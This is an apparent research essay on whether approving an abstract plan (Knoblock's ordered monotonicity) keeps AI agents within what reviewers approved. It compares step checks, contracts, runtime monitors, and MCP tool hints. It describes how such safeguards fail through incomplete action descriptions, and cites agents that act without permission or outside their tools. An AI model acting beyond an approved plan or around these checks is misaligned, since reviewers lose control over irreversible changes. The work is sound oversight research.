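The service must be paused before the data can be migrated, and the data must be migrated before the service can resume, so those two conditions share a level. The backup can go below them, and the credentials below the backup. ALPINE's rules put the archive at the top because it is static.

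| Level | Literals added at this level | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | data migrated, service running, archive exists | pause, migrate, resume |
| 1 | backup exists | back up, pause, migrate, resume |
| 0 | credentials issued | issue credentials, back up, pause, migrate, resume |

Suppose the reviewer approves the three steps at level 2. If the operator descriptions are correct, the system cannot insert a step that pauses the service a second time, undoes the migration or deletes the archive. The reviewer can rely on this without seeing how the system will make the backup or get its credentials.

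The guarantee covers the order of the changes but not their timing. Migration requires only that a backup exist before it starts, so the system may insert the backup after pausing the service rather than before. If the backup takes eight hours, the service is down eight hours longer than the reviewer may have expected, even though every approved condition changes exactly as in the approved plan.

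### When backing up deletes the archive

Now suppose that backing up also deletes the archive, perhaps because the backup program reuses the same storage. If the operator's description omits this effect, the levels stay the same. The reviewer approves a plan that keeps the archive, and the system then deletes it by inserting a backup step that the reviewer never saw. Knoblock's proof is still valid for the operators as described, but the guarantee does not hold for the real system.

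If the description includes the deletion, the backup and the archive have to share a level, because the same operator changes both:

| Level | Literals |
|---|---|
| 2 | data migrated, service running |
| 1 | backup exists, archive exists |
| 0 | credentials issued |

The plan at level 2 has the same three steps as before, but approving it no longer protects the archive, even though keeping the archive was one of the three goals. What happens to the archive now depends on the rest of the problem:

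- *The archive is a goal, and no operator can rebuild it.* The migration needs a backup, and making one destroys the archive, so the problem has no solution. The planner discovers this at level 1, after the reviewer has approved the plan at level 2.
- *The archive is a goal, and an operator can rebuild it from the backup.* The planner inserts the backup and then the rebuilding step. The goal holds at the end, but for a while the backup is the only copy. If the backup is faulty, the archive is lost.
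- *The reviewer expects the archive to survive, but nobody has listed it as a goal.* The planner deletes it and has no reason to rebuild it.

All of this is compatible with ordered monotonicity, because the archive is below the approved level.

When no operator can rebuild the archive, it survives because its existence is a goal, regardless of the abstraction levels. Ordered monotonicity also covers conditions that are not goals and the time before the plan ends, but it protects only literals at the approved level or above.

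Describing the deletion still helps the reviewer. A program can compute the levels before planning starts and warn the reviewer that the archive is below the level they are about to see.

### Which level should the reviewer see?

The reviewer can protect the archive by reviewing the plan at level 1. If the system can rebuild the archive, this plan has five steps: back up, rebuild the archive, pause, migrate and resume. The reviewer can see that the backup deletes the archive and refuse the plan. If the reviewer accepts it, the system only has to add the step that issues credentials, which changes nothing at level 1.

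A reviewer generally has to check the plan at the lowest level that contains a condition they care about. If all the literals collapse into one level, the reviewer has to read the full plan, and the hierarchy saves no effort.

ALPINE's levels depend on how the operators interact, which may not match how people think about the task. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) also forms abstract models by dropping statements about the world, but it uses them to estimate how the user understands the task and to find suitable explanations. Its "complete lattice" contains a model for every possible set of statements.

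The migration example has five literals, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such models. A reviewer who cares about the data, the service and the archive would want the model that keeps exactly those three. But once backing up deletes the archive, only four of the 32 choices satisfy Restriction 1 when the kept literals go above the dropped ones:

- keep nothing;
- keep the data and the service;
- keep the data, the service, the backup and the archive;
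- keep everything.

The reviewer's preferred model is not among them, because a backup inserted later would delete the archive.

A reviewer may also want a step that serves none of the stated goals, such as telling customers before pausing the service. Such a step is unjustified, so the planner would remove it before adding detail. To keep it, someone has to make "customers told" a goal or a precondition. Making it a precondition of pausing the service also ensures that customers are told first.

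### Keeping the system to its described actions

The theorem assumes that the system acts only through the operators in the action model, the set of descriptions from which it plans. An agent that can run any command on a computer might act outside that model, for example by deleting the archive directly to free disk space, and no arrangement of levels would prevent that. To prevent it, the software that carries out the agent's actions would have to reject any action the model doesn't describe.

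It would also have to reject actions that the model describes but the agent inserts for no permitted purpose. Suppose that after the migration, the agent pauses the service again to tidy the database, then resumes it. Both operators are in the model, but these extra steps do not help achieve any condition that the approved plan left out, so they are not part of a refinement and the theorem does not cover them. If the levels come from ALPINE's extended rules, the agent must also follow PRODIGY's restrictions, such as using an operator only for its primary effects.

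The planning model also assumes that every operator has exactly its described effects and that nothing else changes the world. If the migration fails halfway, or a colleague deletes the backup, the system may need a different plan instead of a refinement of the approved one, and the earlier approval does not cover the new plan. The same applies if the planner cannot complete the approved plan and has to return to the level the reviewer saw.

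### Side effects of the approved steps

Whether the reviewer can see everything that the approved steps change depends on which of Knoblock's restrictions produced the levels.

Under Restriction 1, the reviewer sees every described effect of an approved step. Each step in a justified plan at level i has at least one effect on level i or above, since otherwise it could not contribute to the goal at that level. All the effects of an operator share a level, so the step's other effects must be visible too.

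Restriction 2 allows side effects to go lower. Suppose that migrating the data, instead of backing up, deletes the archive. No goal or precondition requires the archive to be gone, so deleting it is not a relevant effect of migration. Restriction 2 requires only that

Level(data migrated) ≥ Level(archive exists).

The archive can therefore go one level below the data. A reviewer at the top level then sees a migration step that appears to change only the data, but at the next level down, the same step also deletes the archive. The deletion does not violate ordered monotonicity, because it belongs to a step from the approved plan. If nobody has made keeping the archive a goal, the planner continues.

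With Restriction 1, the archive would be at the top level with the data. If keeping the archive were a goal, the conflict would appear before the reviewer approved anything.

Restriction 1 often leaves fewer levels, so using it for every review could have significant drawbacks. It would be simpler to keep the levels from Restriction 2 but show the reviewer every effect of each approved step, taken from its level 0 description. This list would not include the preconditions that the abstract plan leaves out. Under either restriction, a reviewer at the top level may not know that the migration requires a backup.

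Abstraction can also hide what a step acts on. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds its abstract plans from a catalogue of tools. When a user asks for weather forecasts, the planner records that a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to. The system chooses the actual values later, and a language model checks only after each call whether the result is for the right city. Shrestha and colleagues point out that this check cannot undo an action on the wrong target. A reviewer who approves the abstract step "delete a database" has not approved deleting any particular database.

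### Unchanged conditions and acceptable means

The system can insert a step that the reviewer would have refused, even if the step leaves every approved condition unchanged. Suppose it can get credentials either by asking an administrator or by copying a colleague's password. Ordered monotonicity permits both, because each makes "credentials issued" true and leaves the data, the service and the archive as they were.

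The designer could add the literal "colleague's password is secret". Copying the password would then have two effects, gaining credentials and making this literal false. Restriction 1 would put both effects on level 0, so a reviewer who wanted to protect the password would have to read the full plan. Restriction 2 would not help, because it requires the side effect to be on a level no higher than the credentials.

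Removing the operator that copies passwords is safer. No remaining operator can then change whether the password is secret, so the new literal is static and can go at the top of the hierarchy. But the protection then comes from limiting what the system can do, and the abstraction levels add nothing.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an approval that directly limits the means an agent may use to run experiments in an automated laboratory. Before a series of experiments, a person approves the objective, the method, the sample wells the agent may use and the number of injections it may make. The agent then works without further approval, and the software checks each submission against these limits.

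A spending limit of this kind would be difficult to protect with levels. If every step uses up part of a budget, every operator has the remaining budget among its effects, so Restriction 1 puts everything the operators can change on one level. Restriction 2 can put the budget on a lower level, but then the budget is not part of the plan that the reviewer approves. Checking the budget before each step avoids both problems.

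### Checking each inserted step instead

A program could protect other approved conditions in the same way. Let K be the set of literals that the reviewer wants to protect. Whenever the system proposes to insert an operator α, the program rejects it if

Eff(α) contains a literal in K or the negation of one.

If every inserted step passes this test and the approved steps stay in order, only the approved steps change anything in K. An ordered refinement gives the same protection, but here the reviewer can choose any set of literals. In the migration example, K can consist of the data, the service and the archive. The program then rejects a backup that deletes the archive, provided the description includes the deletion.

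| | Ordered monotonic levels | Check on each inserted step |
|---|---|---|
| Plans covered | every refinement of every justified abstract plan | the plan that the system proposes |
| Conditions the reviewer can protect | whole levels, as the operators allow | any set of literals |
| If all literals share one level | the reviewer has to read the full plan | the check still works |
| When a conflict appears | when the program computes the levels | when the system proposes the step |
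| If a description omits an effect | no protection against it | no protection against it |

The check may be enough to protect an approval, because the reviewer needs protection only in the plan that the system will carry out. Ordered monotonicity is more useful when the reviewer will not be available later. It ensures in advance that the system will never need to insert a step that changes an approved condition, so the system will not have to ask for permission to insert one. With the check alone, the system may work out most of a plan and then find that it cannot add a step it needs.

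The program should check the complete plan before the system acts. Suppose an agent instead decides on each step as it goes, and pauses the service before it proposes the backup. The check rejects the backup because it would delete the archive. The agent cannot migrate the data without a backup, and it cannot resume the service until the data is migrated, so the service stays down.

Shrestha and colleagues use a looser check. When their language model proposes extra tool calls, a program tests whether those calls and the remaining steps together form a valid plan, taking into account any facts the calls would make false. Like AbTweak, the check protects only what the later steps and the goals require, so a condition that the reviewer merely expects to stay the same is not protected. The program also cannot tell whether an extra call is necessary. Shrestha and colleagues cite the 1991 paper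 by Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang for the idea of an abstract plan, but they do not use it to protect what a human has approved.

### Approving a contract for the task

Some restrictions concern combinations of conditions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, and it may direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but it must not do both without recording a review in between. A check that protects each condition separately would have to forbid at least one of these steps, which would also block the safe sequence of selecting a version, reviewing it and then directing traffic to it.

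Zhu and Wang's own method has a similar purpose to the proposal about levels. A person or a trusted service approves a contract for the whole task. The contract lists required and forbidden conditions, resource limits, and permitted sequences of effects. When the agent adds or replaces a subgoal, a program checks that the new subgoal stays within the contract. It checks again before each protected action takes effect. If a relevant fact or rule has changed, the agent must stop until it receives new authorization.

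They tested the method on 48 cases in which the agent's plan departed from the contract and 48 matching cases in which it did not. No forbidden state occurred in the first group, and the agent completed every task in the second. For comparison, they tested a program with access to the permitted sequences and the agent's full history. It failed to stop 11 violations that involved resources, outdated information or missing evidence for combining results. This suggests that protecting a sequence of changes is not enough when the approval also covers how the changes are made.

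These results apply to small domains with complete, structured descriptions. Zhu and Wang assume that every protected action passes through their program and that the descriptions give its effects correctly. Their method is more flexible than a hierarchy because the contract can permit a change in one situation and forbid it in another. However, the method depends just as much on the action model.

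### Comparing what happened with what was approved

Checking the results of actions can reveal an error in the action model. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks a tool call if its preconditions do not hold or if it would break a policy. After each permitted call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's description. If they do not match, it stops the agent, because any earlier verification of the plan relied on a false description. In the migration example, this would reveal the missing archive only if the description of the backup included a testable statement about the archive.

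EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), compares the lasting changes an operation has made with the changes someone approved, so it can detect a deletion that nobody described. In tests on twelve business tasks, it accepted all correct runs and rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and fault, with three runs of each. But it works only within a controlled boundary, where the program can inspect changes before making them final. A backup program that deletes files on another machine might be outside that boundary.

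A reviewer can also approve the conditions without approving a plan. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. In its example, a user postpones a meeting by one day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight booking must stay the same. The user marks the booking as a fact to preserve, and after the agent has acted, a separate program checks the screen to confirm that the booking is unchanged.

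This check does not require a description of everything the agent's actions might do, but it covers only facts that the user has listed and that are visible on the screen. It also runs after the action, so if a backup has already deleted the only copy of an archive, the check can report the loss but cannot reverse it. To prevent such a loss, the system has to detect that an action will delete something before taking it, or make the change somewhere it can still be cancelled.

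## Can the actions of present AI agents be described well enough?

A program can predict that a backup will delete an archive only if someone has listed the deletion among the backup's effects. Knoblock could rely on designers who wrote out every precondition and effect by hand for a small, closed world. An AI agent today may have hundreds of tools from many developers, and a person or another program has to describe them all accurately.

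Errors in these descriptions have different consequences:

| Error in the description | What happens to the levels | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missing effect | a necessary constraint may be absent | an inserted step can change an approved condition unnoticed |
| Missing precondition | a necessary constraint may be absent | a step may fail when the agent tries it |
| Extra effect | levels may merge needlessly | the planner may rely on a change that never happens |
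| Extra precondition | levels may merge needlessly | the planner may add useless steps or find no plan |

A missing effect is the most dangerous of these for a reviewer, because every step can still succeed and nobody has a reason to look for a problem. A missing precondition makes a step fail, so someone can look for the cause.

### Writing an action model from a text

Research on generating action models mostly uses PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for operators like Knoblock's. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 language models could write PDDL for 101 planning domains. For each domain, the models received a description in ordinary English that listed the predicates and briefly explained each action. The descriptions deliberately left out the preconditions and effects, so the models had to infer them.

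In one domain, a robot moves around a grid and carries keys. One action lets it pick up a new key while dropping the one it was holding. The correct operator has four effects:

- the robot holds the new key;
- the old key is at the robot's position;
- the robot no longer holds the old key;
- the new key is no longer at the robot's position.

The last two are deletions, which the English explanation only implies. If the model leaves out that the robot no longer holds the old key, the robot appears to hold both keys. In the earlier example of two keys and a safe, the same omission would make an impossible plan look correct.

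Hu and colleagues scored the preconditions and effects with F1, which combines the share of the model's listed items that were right with the share of the right items that it listed. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 out of 100 for preconditions and 58.8 for effects. With three chances to correct its syntax from error messages, it reached 65.0 and 67.3.

Files with invalid syntax appear to count as zero in these averages, since no reported F1 score is higher than the share of valid files. After correction, 89.1 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's files were valid. Its average score for effects on those files alone would be about 76.

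The models also made mistakes when they only had to translate. In a second test, the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects in words. GPT-4o's score for effects after correction was 65.2, up from 56.7 in the first test. Its share of valid files stayed at 75.2 per cent, so by the same calculation its score on valid files rose from about 75 to about 87.

Hu and colleagues then examined the errors of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by hand. Of its 101 files, 24 were correct, 12 had syntax errors and 65 had errors of meaning. They report that most errors came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. About 29 per cent of the errors of meaning involved a "deficient or incorrect" effect, and about 7 per cent involved a superfluous one. But the 29 per cent includes wrong effects as well as omitted ones, so it is not the rate of omissions.

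A language model also did poorly at checking generated files for errors of meaning. In a test by Hu and colleagues, its accuracy was 55 per cent and it found only 45 per cent of the faulty files. A reviewer who cannot read PDDL could not have relied on it to check the files.

All of these models are from early 2025 or before, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. *Agent2World* (2025) later reported an F1 score of 69.6 on the same benchmark, compared with 60.1 for repeated syntax correction. It concluded that validators make the files valid more often but do much less to correct their meaning.

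### Passing every test with the wrong model

More recent models did better at a related task. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested language models on 12 standard planning domains that other researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each model had to find the damage and propose repairs. The best model released in 2025 had an F1 score of 0.53 with its default settings, and the best from 2026 had 0.85.

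Each domain also came with test plans. Some had to work in the repaired domain, and others had to fail at a particular action. The table compares two of the strongest results, both with extra reasoning effort, with those of a conventional repair program:

| Method | Share of the correct repairs found | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 0.83 | 0.82 |
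| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The conventional program passes every test by design, because it looks for the smallest set of repairs that makes them all pass. Yet it found well under half of the correct repairs, so an action model can pass all its tests and still be wrong about what the actions do. The language models found more of the damage but were not guaranteed to pass every test. In the Thoughtful domain, both language models passed only 6 per cent of the tests.

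A missing deletion is especially hard to detect with test plans. If no precondition or goal requires a statement to be false, leaving out a deletion can't make a working plan fail, because it only leaves more statements true. The error shows up only in a plan that should fail because an earlier step deleted something a later step needs. To detect the lost archive this way, someone would have to think of testing a plan that uses the archive after the backup.

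Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher do include plans that ought to fail, but their main scores combine preconditions with effects, and additions with removals. A recall of 0.83 means the model missed about one correct repair in six, but it does not show how many of those repairs concerned a missing effect.

Their results also depend on informative names. Without the test plans, GLM 5.2 had to infer each action's purpose from its name, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher excluded one domain because its names are deliberately misleading. Names are a good guide to an action's main effect but may not indicate its side effects. For example, the name "back up" doesn't suggest that an archive will disappear. The domains are also public, so the models may have seen the correct versions in training.

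*PDDLCoder* (2026) uses a benchmark in which a language model writes the PDDL, a planner uses it to find a plan, and a simulator with the correct operators runs the plan. The attempt succeeds if every action can run and the goal holds at the end. The benchmark doesn't compare the generated description with the correct one, and *PDDLCoder* explicitly makes no claim that they are equivalent. The benchmark is a reasonable test of a planner, but a plan can succeed even if it destroys something the goal doesn't mention.

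### Learning what a tool does from its use

Software tools often come with documentation, and a program can also record what happens when an agent uses them. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) used both to generate a "contract" for each tool. The contract lists the information the tool requires and produces, a level of risk and sometimes a cost. Another program then uses the contracts to show the agent only the tools it needs for its next step.

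Babu and Iyer tested this on 102 tasks with 100 invented tools for calendars, email and files. Agents succeeded in 98.0 per cent of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the contracts, and in 99.0 per cent when they used the correct contracts. The average number of tools agents had to choose from fell from 100 to one.

These figures are much better than those for PDDL, but the task is easier. The contracts record only what a tool produces and have no field for what it removes. That is enough to select the next tool. In the database migration, a contract could correctly state that the backup tool produces a backup, and an agent using that contract could complete every task, even though the tool also deletes the archive. The success rate therefore doesn't show whether the contracts leave out deletions.

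Recording the state before and after each use could reveal the deletion if the record includes the archive. Contract2Tool's records come mainly from successful runs in a simulated environment. The program accepts only variables from a list fixed in advance, so an effect on something outside the list cannot appear in the contract, however often it occurs.

Language models also overlook side effects when they are given the rules. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a model works out the new state after each action. When an action affected several objects, the model sometimes updated only some of them. *ProRAC* connects this with the ramification problem, the old difficulty in AI of accounting for an action's indirect effects. The model also sometimes changed objects unrelated to the action.

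### What tools declare about themselves

Many tools already carry a partial description of their effects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, which may run on servers that belong to other organisations. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach four hints to each tool. The project's own account, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives their meanings and the values that a program should assume if a hint is absent:

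| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool changes nothing | false |
| destructiveHint | its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true |
| idempotentHint | repeating the same call is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside entities | true |

Only the first hint is of much use for building levels, because a tool that changes nothing has no effects and so adds no constraints. The hint that a tool is destructive does not identify what the tool deletes, so a cautious program would have to assume that it can change anything. Under Restriction 1, a single such tool would merge all the changeable literals and leave no abstraction.

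The program could instead check each inserted step and reject every tool marked as destructive, but this would miss tools that only add something and still change a condition the reviewer cares about. For example, emailing customers about the migration destroys nothing, but it makes the condition "customers have not heard about the migration" false.

The documentation of one of the protocol's official software kits, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, also warns that the hints may not describe a tool accurately, and that programs should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server. The project's 2026 account points out that a server can declare a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. It distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which must be enforced. A protected plan needs contracts, because its guarantee fails if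 the description is false.

Developers can describe a tool inaccurately without being dishonest. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares tools' descriptions with their code and notes that the two can differ when developers change the code without updating the documentation or disclose only part of what the code does.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers with 2,766 tools and found that 58.8 per cent of the tools had no hints. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none. The study found no fatal errors in the formal descriptions of the tools' inputs. Developers evidently describe how to call a tool much more reliably than they describe what it will change.

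Finding the destructive tools afterwards is difficult too. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people went through 40 software repositories and identified 319 destructive tools. The study's automatic program had flagged only 54 of them. It had missed 131 entirely, often because developers had registered them indirectly, and had found 134 without recognising them as destructive. When the results were weighted to represent the wider sample of 1,000 repositories, about 90 per cent of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server.

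In a separate sample of 60 tools, human judges disagreed about whether five were destructive. All five made changes that the judges considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Whether a change matters can depend on the task, so a single yes-or-no label may be wrong for some users even when the developer chose it carefully.

These gaps matter more as agents go beyond looking things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27 to 65 per cent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

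### When an action's outcome is unknown

Even a complete list of effects may not be enough. In Knoblock's model, a planner knows an operator's effects as soon as it runs, but an agent that calls a tool over a network may receive no reply and not know whether the call had any effect.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that submits a payment for an invoice but gets no acknowledgement. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes that the payment went through, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund to be safe, it may get money back for a payment it never made.

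A literal such as "invoice paid" cannot distinguish one payment from two. If the literal is on an approved level, ordered monotonicity would still forbid the agent to insert a second payment, but it would also prevent the agent from correcting a failed first payment. The tool has to solve this problem, which it could do by letting the agent check the outcome or by ignoring repeated requests.

Reversing an action causes a related problem. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. "Offer open" is then false again in the planner's description, but the supplier has incurred costs that no later step by the agent removes. A planner that counts a condition as restored may therefore misrepresent the world even if every literal has the right value.

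Trofimov and Novikov identify eight failures of this kind and the capabilities that tools would need to rule them out. None of those capabilities can be fully expressed with the hints in MCP, the shared standard. But a company that builds both the agent and its tools can add the missing information itself, so a protected plan is more realistic for its agent than for one that uses whatever tools it finds.

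### What people approve today

Several systems already have a review step that the proposal could build on. The agent in *Magentic-UI* (2025) shows the user its plan in an editor before acting, and the user can change the plan and then accept it. During the task, the system counts completed steps to show progress. *Magentic-UI* hypothesizes that this lets people supervise the agent less closely.

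Less supervision is safe only if the agent cannot do anything important that the plan leaves out. Counting completed steps cannot establish this. In the migration example, the system could report that it had completed all three steps, pausing the service, moving the data and resuming the service, even though a backup had deleted the archive.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju studied how much users trusted an agent and how well they worked with it on everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. The agent, based on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan, and the user edited it. The agent then turned the plan into actions, which the user could follow one at a time. All the tools were functions that the researchers had defined in a simulated environment.

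He, Demartini and Gadiraju judged performance mainly by the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the actions. These measures help show whether a person and an agent can complete a task together, but a high score does not show that the person would notice a harmful side effect. Testing that would require giving reviewers plans with such effects, some visible at the level under review and some only at a more detailed level, and counting how often they objected. The users in this study also stayed involved during execution, whereas the proposal is for reviewers who approve a plan and then leave.

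Approving actions one at a time does not fill the gap either. The MCP project reported in 2026 that no program using the protocol displayed the hints in its approval prompts. It also reported that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and instead confine the agent to a restricted environment, while businesses want more detailed descriptions than the protocol offers.

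A program can also check each call. *ToolGate* (2026) lets the agent choose only tools whose preconditions hold, and updates its record of the state only if the result satisfies the tool's declared effects. This would keep an agent close to its action model, but the agent could still choose a tool that does not serve the approved plan. Zhu and Wang's approved contracts come closer to the proposal, but they do not hold the agent to a particular abstract plan.

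### Agents that ignore the description

An accurate description of an agent's actions helps only if the agent follows it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four language models on problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions, using several prompting strategies and agent designs. The agents usually failed to reach the goal, and their most frequent error was attempting actions whose preconditions did not hold.

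The agents could sometimes inspect the current state before acting, but they tended to act without checking, even when the action was dangerous or impossible. They also rarely recognised that a problem had no solution, although the instructions had mentioned that possibility. When a plan is under review, this matters as much as the errors. If making a backup would destroy an archive that must survive, the agent should report that the task is impossible. An agent that keeps trying may find a way to do it that the reviewer would have refused.

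Elaborate strategies did not solve the problem, and the most expensive cost up to 20 or 30 times as much without improving the average success rate. The study recommends a separate validator that blocks actions whose preconditions do not hold. This validator could also check inserted steps against the reviewer's list of protected conditions, so the agent would not need to understand the action model.

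The validator has to control every route by which the agent can act, because a guarantee about the steps in a plan does not cover actions outside the plan. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model sometimes went ahead without the user's permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.
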